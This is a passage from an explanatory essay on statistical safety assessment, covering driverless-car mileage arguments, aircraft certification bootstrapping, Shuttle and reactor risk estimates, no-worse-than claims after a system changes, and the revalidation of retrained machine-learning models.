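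The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. If the backup does not use machine learning, engineers can check it with established methods. An earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), calls such a backup only part of the solution. To make a car 100 times as safe as a human driver, the backup would have to recognise nearly every dangerous situation that the main system gets wrong, and recognising danger is much of what makes driving hard.

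If there is one death, the same formula requires about 1.56 billion miles, instead of 69 million, for the assessor who began 90% sure to reach 95%. The increase is so large because the calculation now uses the least favourable assumption, that a car meeting the goal would almost never kill anyone. A death is then strong evidence that this car does not meet the goal. Under the ordinary rule, one death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

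More driving cannot support a claim stricter than the original goal either, because the assessor never stated a belief about anything better.

Assessors who try to be cautious can still overestimate safety. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for one question can give too optimistic an answer to another, for instance if the assessor wants the average failure rate instead of the chance of meeting a target. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem with the data. A monitor that can stop a car may fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to use the log cautiously.

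Like the RAND study, the basic method assumes that each mile is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds, oddly, that a few failures can allow confidence to keep growing towards certainty. This is presumably because scattered failures show that the tests were not all repeating the same easy case.

The calculation above applies when the car and its driving conditions stay the same. After a major update or a move to another city, the assessor must also justify a belief about how the new failure rate compares with the old one.

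### From a small fleet to a large one

Airliners enter service with far less accident-free operation than these calculations require, yet they have been very safe. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation that starts from the possibility that the software contains no dangerous faults. Software doesn't wear out, so a program without faults will never fail.

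Let q be the probability that the software is free of dangerous faults, and let f be the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. The chance of n flights without a failure is then:

q + (1 − q)(1 − f)^n

The second part shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first does not. If regulators are 99% sure that the software is free of dangerous faults, the chance that the fleet completes its whole lifetime without a software catastrophe is at least 99%, even over a billion flights. This avoids the difficulty with failure rates, which is that a failure will eventually happen at any fixed rate above zero.

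Regulators will also want some protection in case the software does have a fault, and a clean record can provide it. Nobody knows f, so Rushby and colleagues use the value that gives the worst forecast. The table compares their formula's results for that value with the results for Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who knows only the record.

| Length of the next stage, compared with all clean flights so far | Chance of no failure, knowing only the record | If 90% sure of no dangerous fault | If 99% sure |
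|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 10 times as long | 9% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 times as long | 1% | 90.5% | 99.1% |

A new airliner might make about 1,000 test flights, while the A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by 2014. A regulator can't predict safety over that many flights from so few tests. But to approve an aircraft, the regulator initially needs confidence only in its first six months of service, when few are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they add to the evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger, and so on. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping, and claim that it is the first scientific explanation of why certification works in practice.

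Gradual growth can limit the harm from a serious fault, because the fault will probably cause its first accident while the fleet is small, and the authorities can then ground the aircraft before many more people die. It does not make the software any safer. If regulators are 99% sure that the software has no dangerous fault, the 1% chance that it has one remains however slowly the fleet grows. The method therefore risks a first accident and relies on people being able to respond to it. That is tolerable for an airliner, but not for the kind of AI system that Yudkowsky fears, because nobody would survive to respond.

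The value of q is also uncertain. The main aviation standard has 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical. Meeting more objectives should justify more confidence, but nobody had measured how much more. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect to fail at some point, then comparing the answers with service records. Those figures would also have to include failures caused by faulty specifications, like the 737 MAX's.

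"No dangerous fault" is hardly a believable starting assumption for a driverless car, because its software learns from examples and such systems make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a very low failure rate as the goal instead of perfection. With any failure rate above zero, the chance of no deaths keeps falling toward zero as the distance ahead grows. A car that just met their goal would have a 90% chance of no deaths in its next billion miles but only a 34% chance in its next 10 billion. In a version of the staged argument for driverless cars that Salako and Muhammad describe, Peter Bishop and colleagues make forecasts only for a limited period ahead and renew them as safe driving accumulates.

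Software updates complicate both versions of the argument. Accident-free flights or miles are evidence about the software version that completed them, and a new release may contain a fault that the old one did not. Airlines can keep the same flight-control software for years, but a company that updates its cars' software every few weeks must either restart the count each time or find a good reason to believe that the update did not make the cars less safe.

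## How dangerous were new systems at first, compared with what was predicted?

A new system has almost no safety record, so engineers have to calculate its risk. Their main method, probabilistic risk assessment, derives the chance of an accident from the chances that individual parts will fail and the ways those failures can combine. Rocket and reactor engineers have used it for decades, so we can compare their estimates with what happened. The early risk was usually several times higher than a careful calculation would have suggested, although the size of the gap is hard to measure.

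### Calculating an accident that has never happened

Boyer (2017), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, teaches the method as NASA uses it. It has four main steps.

1. Analysts list the events that could start an accident. One example is a leak of hydrazine, a rocket fuel, inside a spacecraft.
2. They trace what could follow each event. The crew may or may not notice the leak, valves may or may not shut it off, and the fuel may or may not damage the flight computers.
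3. For each step that could go wrong, they draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of part failures that would cause it.
4. They give each part failure a probability, taken from service records, tests or judgement. They then multiply along each path and add up the paths that end in a loss.

Suppose either of two valves can stop the leak, and each fails to close once in 1,000 attempts. The fault tree for "the leak continues" has two branches:

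- Both valves fail for separate reasons: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.
- One cause, such as a maintenance error, disables both: 0.047 × 0.001 = 0.000047.

The total is 0.000048, or about 1 in 21,000. The 0.047 is a standard estimate of how often a part's twin fails when the part does. An analyst who forgot the second branch would underestimate the risk by a factor of 48. If a leak starts on one flight in 100, and an unstopped leak destroys the spacecraft half the time, this path adds 0.01 × 0.000048 × 0.5 to the risk, or about one loss in 4 million flights.

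The total omits accidents that nobody thought of and understates the risk from those that analysts wrongly consider almost impossible.

### From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 35

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA employees' estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

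NASA launched 135 Shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate of the risk had been right, and about 40% if the engineers' estimate had been right.

Several other people estimated the same risk. Most of the figures below come from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded study by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett. The 1986 figure comes from the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

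| Date | Source of the estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Consultants, from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Consultants, using more failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1986, just after *Challenger* | Contractor's study for NASA | 1 in 78 |
| 1995 | NASA's first risk assessment, of limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
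| 2003–2010 | NASA's full risk assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| 1981–2011 | Actual losses | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 |

The 1983 estimate is the most interesting because the consultants made it before any Shuttle had been lost, and it was within a factor of two of the eventual record. Feynman describes a safety officer at the launch range who took a similar approach, counting 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

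NASA officials rejected the comparison because the earlier rockets had carried no crew. They wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

The estimates did not improve steadily either. NASA's most optimistic assessment in the table dates from 1998, five years before the loss of *Columbia*.

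### Working backwards to the first flight

After *Columbia*, NASA built a much fuller risk assessment, with contributions from almost 200 engineers, astronauts and others. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues report a risk of 1 in 85 per mission, with a range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. They write that this agrees well with the two losses in 129 missions up to then, or 1 in 65. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because their estimate is for the Shuttle as it flew in 2009, after NASA had corrected the causes of both accidents, while 1 in 65 is an average over nearly three decades.

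NASA then used the model to estimate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at the start. Analysts began with the final design and undid the changes one at a time, in reverse order, recalculating the risk each time. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes the newspaper Florida Today, which reported an estimated risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end. Orr (2015), a review of errors in the Shuttle's flight software, cites NASA's published estimate of 1 in 12 for the first flight.

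The Shuttle's risk fell overall, but not steadily. According to *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), it hardly changed over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40%. In the late 1990s it rose by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's foam and more debris began to hit the Shuttle. The changes after *Columbia* cut the risk by about 35%.

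The flight record is only a rough check on these early figures. If the risk of losing a flight was 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely, as it did. Over the whole programme, the reconstruction implies at least 3.8 losses on average, even if every flight after the 25th was as safe as the last ones. The programme had two losses, and a total that low or lower would still happen about a quarter of the time. The record is compatible with the reconstruction, but it fits the engineers' 1 in 100 at least as well. The case for 1 in 9 depends on what engineers learned about the O-rings and the foam, not on the number of accidents.

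Hindsight probably biases that knowledge. After an accident, analysts study its cause closely and give it a high probability. They may still rate as minor a fault that was just as dangerous but never destroyed a Shuttle. So the reconstruction may exaggerate the risk from the two causes that led to disaster and miss other risks.

The 1983 consultants used failure data and came much closer to the Shuttle's real risk than the managers did. Anyone could also have counted the earlier rocket failures. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, but that is true only of the exact figure.

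### Risks that analysts missed or played down

Benjamin and colleagues asked how much of a new system's risk a careful calculation would miss. They distinguish unknown risks, which nobody has thought of, from underappreciated ones, which people know about but underrate. Both Shuttle accidents had underappreciated causes. Engineers already knew that cold could make O-rings fail and that foam could damage the Shuttle.

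One analysis measured the gap by removing from NASA's reconstruction what people had learned from the two shuttle accidents. It gave debris strikes and booster failures the low probabilities that NASA calculated much later, about 1 in 940 and 1 in 1,500. This lowers the estimated risk of the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. The reconstructed risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found just before the *Challenger* launch, and about three times before the 87th flight.

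The factor of five is an informed guess, because nobody made a detailed assessment in 1981. Both numbers in the ratio come from the same model. Benjamin and colleagues assume that a 1981 assessment would have rated the two hazards about as low as NASA did after fixing them, but a good analyst at the time might have been more worried or made other mistakes.

Other rockets give more direct evidence that early flights are dangerous. Of the 19 launch systems in the study, 15 had flown at least five times by 1999. In the first five launches of each, 21 of 75 failed (28%), compared with about 7% of all launches of the 19 systems up to 1999. Early success was not a reliable sign of safety. The Ukrainian Zenit rocket had no failures in its first five launches but five in the next 25.

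Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how much higher each rocket's initial risk was than the part that came from known causes.

| Launch system | Failures in the first five launches | Failures in all launches to 1999 | Initial risk as a multiple of known risk | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | 3 | 88 of 1,573 | about 10 | Developed under extreme time pressure |
| Atlas | 3 | 39 of 297 | about 3 | Fairly strong time pressure |
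| Delta | 1 | 14 of 271 | about 1 | Based on the earlier Thor rocket |
| Space Shuttle | 0 | 1 of 94 | about 5 | Time pressure and a complex new design |

Delta had the smallest gap because many of the faults that would have made it fail had already appeared in Thor launches. Five of Thor's first ten launches failed, and Delta's designers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

No one had made a risk assessment for the early rockets, so their multiples compare the failure rate of early flights with that of later ones, not with a forecast. In effect, Benjamin and colleagues treat the later, lower rate as the risk known at the first flight and attribute the rest of the early risk to causes nobody had understood. This is reasonable if engineers found and fixed a fault, but less so if manufacturing or launch crews simply got better.

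They conclude that the gap widens with time pressure, new technology, complicated connections between parts, designs scaled up beyond anyone's experience, and managers who put cost or schedule ahead of safety. All of these are plausible, but four programmes are too few to show which matter most. For example, Soyuz and Atlas were rushed, but they also first flew in 1957 and 1958, when everyone was new to building large rockets.

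Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the calculated risk, as engineers already do for weight and cost. For a new system built carefully with familiar technology, they would double the figure. For one with new technology, a tight schedule and managers who give cost the same priority as safety, they would multiply it by five, and in the worst conditions by ten. If NASA will accept at most one loss in 100 flights, a vehicle of the second kind would need a calculated risk of no more than 1 in 500.

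According to the fitted curves, the early excess risk halved about every 40 flights, because engineers usually corrected a fault once it had caused a failure. These smooth curves describe the Shuttle poorly, since its risk stayed almost level until the first disaster. Risk falls when engineers find and fix faults, which may not happen during 40 uneventful flights.

Cross and Vesely (2018) found in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launchers had failed significantly more often than risk assessments predicted. So they based their own estimate on past failures, much as the range safety officer had done. They counted which parts had failed on the first two flights of launchers between 1980 and 2017, and combined the rates for a hypothetical two-stage rocket. They estimated a 13% chance that it would fail on its first flight, or 9%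 if some of its parts had been tested as thoroughly as five flights would test them. The data are limited, and the rate for solid-fuel motors depends on a single failure.

NASA has lately been reluctant to give such numbers. Before Artemis II carried a crew around the Moon in 2026, the chair of its mission management team, John Honeycutt, would not give a specific risk, although NASA had published a figure of 1 in 125 for the Orion capsule before its uncrewed flight in 2022, according to KRDO. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* reports Honeycutt's remark that only about half of new rockets have succeeded on their first launch, a much lower rate than the 14 of 19 in Benjamin and colleagues' data. The rate evidently depends heavily on which rockets are included. Artemis II flew past the Moon on 6 April, but one successful flight is not enough to tell whether the risk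 was 1 in 125 or 1 in 10.

### How many reactors have melted?

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first modern probabilistic risk assessment. It estimated that an American power reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. Later estimates for American plants mostly fell between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year, and makers of the newest designs calculate a chance of less than 1 in a million.

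By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in that time, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate, though the result depends on what one counts.

| Count | Number | Reactor-years for each |
|---|---|---|
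| Accidents of a kind the 1975 study had covered | 1 | 15,000 |
| Core-melt accidents | 3 | 5,000 |
| Reactors that melted in those accidents | 5 | 3,000 |
| The same, plus smaller melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France | 8 | 1,900 |

The third and fourth rows are higher because three reactors melted at Fukushima and because a few fuel channels or assemblies had melted in lesser-known accidents at other power reactors. The study predicted a risk per reactor, so counting reactors is the closer match. However, the three Fukushima melts are not independent evidence, because one tsunami caused them all.

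Benjamin and colleagues get the first row by leaving out Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. At Three Mile Island, poor instruments misled the operators, a factor the study had not included in its calculation. At Chernobyl, operators took dangerous actions that risk analysis at the time did not cover. The remaining rate of 1 in 15,000 is close to the prediction, so the study may have been right about the accidents it considered. But a rate that omits accidents because analysts failed to foresee them cannot show that the analysts' total was right.

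A better reason to leave out Chernobyl is that its Soviet design was very unlike the American reactors that the study examined. Without it, the count is two accidents, or one per 7,500 reactor-years. American reactors alone had one accident in nearly 4,000 reactor-years by 2012. If the true rate were one per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be about one in six, so the American record alone isn't enough to refute the study.

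Even the worldwide count is weak evidence. If the predicted rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years were right, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,080 reactor-years would be about 4%. The prediction therefore looks too low, but three accidents are too few to show by how much. The 95% range for the true rate runs from about one accident per 1,700 reactor-years to one per 24,000.

Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the prediction. Ending the count soon after an accident exaggerates the rate. But at that rate, there would have been five or six more accidents in the next 11,000 reactor-years, and there was only one. Reactors probably did become safer, perhaps because operators and regulators changed training and control rooms after Three Mile Island.

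Boyer notes that regulators had shelved the 1975 study before that accident, and afterwards found that it offered insights they could not easily have got any other way. A risk assessment can therefore help find weaknesses even when its estimate of the total risk is wrong. For the newest reactors, that estimate can't practically be tested by operation alone. Showing that a design's core melts less than once in a million reactor-years would take 3 million reactor-years without a melt, or about 7,000 years with today's number of reactors.

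### Did each new generation of jets start out more dangerous?

Airbus sorts jets into four generations, which entered service from 1952, 1964, 1980 and 1988. In Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025*, the latest ten-year averages are 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights for the first generation, 1.11 for the second, 0.14 for the third and 0.04 for the fourth. The last two figures are a fairer comparison because they cover the same years, while the first two date from decades ago, when flying in general was more dangerous.

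The report cannot show how dangerous each generation was when it was new, because each curve begins in the generation's tenth year. The data also start in 1958, which leaves out the Comets that broke up in 1953 and 1954. And a generation can include new models. Airbus puts the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation, so its two early crashes are counted in an average that comes mostly from older aircraft.

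The Airbus A320, the first fourth-generation jet, had three fatal crashes on passenger flights in its first six years with airlines, in India, France and Poland. At the fourth generation's present rate, three fatal accidents would be expected in about 75 million flights. All the world's jets made only about 80 million flights in those six years, and the A320 accounted for a small share of them, so its early fatal accident rate was many times higher than its generation's rate today. In the Indian and French crashes, the crews had probably put the automatic controls in the wrong mode, which fits Leveson's observation that pilots made new kinds of errors in computerised cockpits.

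Some of the later improvement would have happened anyway, because airline flying was becoming safer. Even so, the A320 had a much better early safety record than the first jet airliner, the Comet. Three Comets broke up in flight within a year, out of a fleet of about 20. By the end of 1993, airlines had taken delivery of more than 400 A320s. Successive generations of aircraft therefore probably did start with lower accident rates, although two aircraft types are too few to prove it.

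### Why airliners were easier to predict

A new airliner usually has a close predecessor with a long record, and Downer argued that this record is what regulators really rely on. Delta rockets had the same advantage. The Shuttle had no close predecessor because it combined rockets, a spacecraft and a glider in a way that nobody had tried.

Feynman noted that aircraft engine makers usually work from the bottom up. They test the materials, then parts such as bearings, and only then the whole engine, so they find most faults while these are cheap to fix and easy to understand. NASA instead had the Shuttle's main engine designed and assembled all at once. When turbine blades cracked, engineers had to test complete engines to find out why, and a simple repair could mean redesigning the engine. The Shuttle engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first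 half of that time.

Aviation also had stricter rules than NASA about what counted as a failure. The FAA treated a cracked turbine blade as a failed one, which left time to replace it before it broke. NASA came to accept cracks and counted only a broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

Airliners also fly far more often than rockets. A new type can make 40 flights in a few weeks, some of them before it carries any passengers, while NASA took more than a decade to launch its first 50 Shuttle missions. A fault during a rocket launch can also destroy the vehicle and the evidence of what went wrong.

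Feynman admired the Shuttle's flight software. Programmers checked it line by line, then in larger sections, before a separate team tried to find errors in the whole. Even so, according to Orr, NASA's reconstruction gives a 1 in 600 chance that a software error would have killed the crew during the first launch. That is about 2% of the flight's total risk, but far higher than anyone would accept in an airliner.

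## When may the record of an old system count for a changed one?

An older airliner's record helps us judge a new one only if much the same things cause or prevent failures in both. A redesign can change those things, and so can using the same machine somewhere else.

A system's failure rate is an average over the situations it operates in, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose a driverless car crashes on one in a million dry trips and one in 10,000 icy trips. In a city where one trip in 1,000 is icy, it crashes about once in 910,000 trips. In a city where one trip in ten is icy, the same car crashes about once in 92,000. A clean record of 500,000 trips in the first city would include only about 500 icy trips, so it would provide almost no evidence of how safely the car drives on ice.

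The same arithmetic shows when a record does carry over. If the car is unchanged and the dangerous conditions are rarer in the new city, it must fail less often there, even if nobody knows the exact chances. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) uses this reasoning to justify stress tests, in which engineers give a system more than its usual share of hard cases. A system that does well in such tests should do at least as well in ordinary use, unless the engineers were wrong about which cases are hard.

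### How sure is "no worse"?

A no-worse-than claim holds that a changed system, or the same system in a new place, is at least as safe as before. Nobody can be certain of this, so Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, express it as a probability:

φ = P(new failure rate ≤ old failure rate)

Even a small doubt that a changed system is as safe as the old one can greatly raise its expected failure rate. Suppose a reactor's old shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands, and an assessor is 99% sure that the replacement is no worse. If the assessor knows nothing else about the replacement, the worst case is a 99% chance that it only matches the old system and a 1% chance that it fails every time. Its expected failure rate is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 in 100, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt.

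Strigini (2025) gives a more realistic example than a shutdown system that always fails, which the first test would expose. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger who boards a brand-new model, knowing nothing more about it, accepts an accident risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. Safe flights under close monitoring would then justify more confidence in that model.

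The value of φ has to come from evidence about the change, and Salako and colleagues describe several kinds. Fixing a known bug usually helps but sometimes introduces another, so φ should reflect how often similar fixes have backfired. Better development methods are likely to produce a better system, but the new system may have turned out unusually badly for its method, or the old one unusually well. Adding an independent monitor that can stop the machine gives a stronger argument, because the new system should then fail dangerously only where the old one would have too, unless the monitor itself causes dangerous failures.

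Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to skip φ and use what people believed about the old system as the prior for the new one, even when the new system is certainly better. An improvement can make a fault rarer, and so harder to find, without removing it. For example, suppose the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail one time in ten. If the new system had the same odds, 100 tests without a failure would almost rule out the bad case and leave an expected failure rate of about 1 in 380,000. But if the improvement meant that the bad case failed only one time in 1,000, 100 tests would probably miss it. The expected failure rate would then be about 1 in 2,100, which is 180 times higher.

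### A winter record for summer driving

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, combine a no-worse-than claim with both the old record and the new one. In their example, a driverless car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and now has to drive there in spring and summer. They count scenarios, which are traffic situations that the car either handles safely or does not. The assessor wants to know whether the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, and starts with three beliefs:

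- The car has an 80% chance of failing in no more than 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- It has the same chance of doing that well in summer.
- There is a 90% chance that it is no worse in summer than in winter. The reason is that difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones.

Conservative Bayesian inference makes the least favourable assumptions that these beliefs allow. A formula from Salako and colleagues gives four possibilities. The table shows what happens to each over 1,000 winter scenarios and 200 summer ones, all without a failure.

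| What may be true of the car | Starting probability | Chance of the clean winter record | Chance of the clean summer record | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1 time in 10,000 in both seasons | 70% | 90% | 98% | 0.621 |
| Fails just over 1 time in 1,000 in both | 10% | 37% | 82% | 0.030 |
| Never fails in winter, but just over 1 time in 1,000 in summer | 10% | 100% | 82% | 0.082 |
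| Always fails in winter, but 1 time in 10,000 in summer | 10% | 0% | 98% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.733. The car is safe enough for summer in only the first and last rows, which add up to 0.621, so the assessor can be 84.7% confident that it is safe enough (0.621 / 0.733). Without the winter record, the same calculation gives 82.7%. The assessor could have gained those two percentage points by driving about 160 more summer scenarios instead of 1,000 winter ones.

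Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones, which is not far from 160. But they report higher confidence than the table does, 84.4% without the winter record and 89.9% with it. Those percentages look too high for a worst case, because the four possibilities in the table fit all three beliefs and give lower confidence. On either calculation, a winter scenario is worth only about an eighth to a sixth of a summer one.

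The benefit levels off because winter driving can remove only some of the doubt. A clean winter record is good evidence that the car is not unsafe in both seasons, and a longer record would almost rule that out. But a car that is perfect in winter and unsafe in summer would also have a clean winter record, however long it was, and only summer driving can reveal the problem. With these beliefs, confidence never rises above about 86%, which it reaches after roughly 2,200 winter scenarios.

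The 90% is the weakest number in the example. Fewer difficult scenarios are a good reason to expect a safer summer, but they don't justify choosing 90% over 80% or 99%. The list of difficult conditions might also leave out something more common in summer, such as children playing in the street.

### Moving to another city

Zhao and colleagues had already used the same method for a driverless car that moves to another city. Their assessor is 95% confident, after 69 million miles without a death in the first city, that the car is at least as safe there as a human driver. To be equally confident about the second city, the assessor needs more death-free miles there.

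| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous for the car | Further miles needed there |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 99%, the assessor could instead drive about 24 million more miles in the first city and none in the second. A mile in the first city is therefore worth almost as much as one in the second, whereas a winter scenario was worth much less than a summer one. The relative value depends on the assessor's doubts and on how much evidence there is already, so no standard discount for old evidence would suit every case.

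In the third row, the car needs more miles in the second city than in the first, even though the assessor thinks the second city is probably no more dangerous. This is because the assessor began with a strong belief about the car's safety in the first city, but has only an 80% belief that its safety is no worse in the second. An assessor who can defend a direct belief about the car's safety in the second city should include that as well.

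A long clean record in the first city can even reduce confidence that the car is safe in the second, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. If we are 80% confident that the car is no less safe in the second city, there is still a 20% chance that it is less safe there. In the worst case, that whole 20% is the chance that the car is almost perfect in the first city and unsafe in the second. A longer clean record in the first city makes this case more likely, because it is the kind of record an almost perfect car would have.

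This doesn't happen if the assessor can defend a stronger claim, that the new system is probably no worse *whatever the old failure rate turns out to be*. An added safety monitor can justify that claim, because it should help a poor system and a good one alike. Better development methods usually cannot, because a record that shows the old system to be exceptionally good also makes it harder to beat. Under the stronger claim, more old evidence always helps, but confidence can never exceed:

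φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

Here n is the number of uses of the new system without a failure, p is the highest acceptable failure rate, and ε is the lower rate the engineers aimed for. Before the new system is used, n is zero and the limit is φ. An assessor who is 90% sure that the change did no harm therefore cannot become more than 90% confident from old evidence alone. In the winter example, 200 summer scenarios without a failure would raise the limit only to 91.5%.

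### What the rules accept

Few safety rules use calculations like these. The electronics standard IEC 61508 accepts a "proven in use" argument only for an identical system under identical conditions. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) explains that in practice this means exactly the same program on the same chip, with a record of at least a year. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) states that the lowest of the standard's four safety levels requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. By the 3/n rule, this record supports a claim of at most one such failure per 100,000 hours.

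Schäbe and Braband also require operators to notice and log every failure, and to record when each unit was running. The units must have run in conditions typical of the new use. If engineers fix a bug, they usually have to treat the result as a different component and start a new record.

The 2003 edition of EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling, recommends a million hours of operation for its two highest safety levels. It also recommends at least two years of experience with different equipment, a safety analysis, and detailed records of even minor changes. A million hours without a failure support a claim of at most one failure per 333,000 hours, but even the less strict of those two levels allows only one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. The operating record is therefore about 30 times too short to show on its own that a system meets that level, and the safety analysis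 has to provide the remaining evidence.

Salako and colleagues think it is reasonable to call the demand for an identical system "too Draconian". A small change rarely ruins a system, so throwing away its whole record wastes evidence. They are right about the statistics, but the strict rule has the practical advantage that a manufacturer cannot simply declare its own change harmless.

American rules for medical devices are more lenient. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the difference must raise no new kinds of safety question, and the manufacturer must provide data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.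 Laboratory tests are often enough, and most applications include no clinical trial.

The older device may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one. Suppose a chain has ten such steps, and at each step the claim that the newer device is no worse than the older one independently has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten claims are true is about 60%. Each comparison can look convincing even if the last device has little in common with the first.

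Aviation regulators also let manufacturers build on an earlier approval. A type certificate is the regulator's approval of an aircraft design, and the manufacturer of a derivative aircraft can apply to amend the existing certificate instead of seeking a new one. The FAA certified the original Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 under an amended version of the same certificate.

In principle, a changed aircraft must meet the safety rules in force when the manufacturer applies for approval of the change. But parts that the change does not affect can stay under the older rules, and so can the whole aircraft if the regulator decides that the change is not "significant". A change is significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold. A manufacturer can also keep an older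 rule if meeting the newer one would be impractical or would add little safety, and can cite service experience as evidence.

The last test is close to the right one, because it asks whether the reasons for trusting the old aircraft still apply. But someone has to know what those reasons were, and the people best placed to know usually work for the manufacturer, which saves money if the regulator decides that the reasons still apply.

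### Why retrained software fits badly

A programmer who fixes a bug in ordinary software may change ten lines and can argue that the rest works as before. Retraining a neural network can change millions of numbers at once, and engineers cannot say which behaviour each number controls. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that engineers have to revalidate the whole system after any retraining. They write that "relearning is not allowed" under the proven-in-use rules, so a company that retrains its model to improve it can no longer count the old model's safety record.

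Training a model on new data can also make it lose some of what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* names this as a risk of updating a model in small steps instead of retraining it from scratch. An updated model could therefore do better on average but fail in a rare situation that its predecessor handled.

A company could try to estimate φ from its own history of updates. Suppose it wants to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 1% of its updates make the system less safe. By the 3/n rule, it needs about 300 comparable updates, none of which reduced safety. At one update a week, that takes almost six years. The company would also have to know whether each update had reduced safety, and accidents are usually too rare to reveal that within a week. In practice it would have to judge updates by simulations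 and near misses, which may not track the accident rate.

The US Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid changes in configuration among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests of AI systems.

Some regulators respond by freezing the model. A European draft on drug manufacturing, quoted by ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, would keep models that go on learning during use out of critical applications. Since 2022, American law has instead let a manufacturer ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan has to describe the changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model within the plan's limits without a new application. This approach relies on the test procedure rather than the old record, so it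 works only as well as the tests detect harm.

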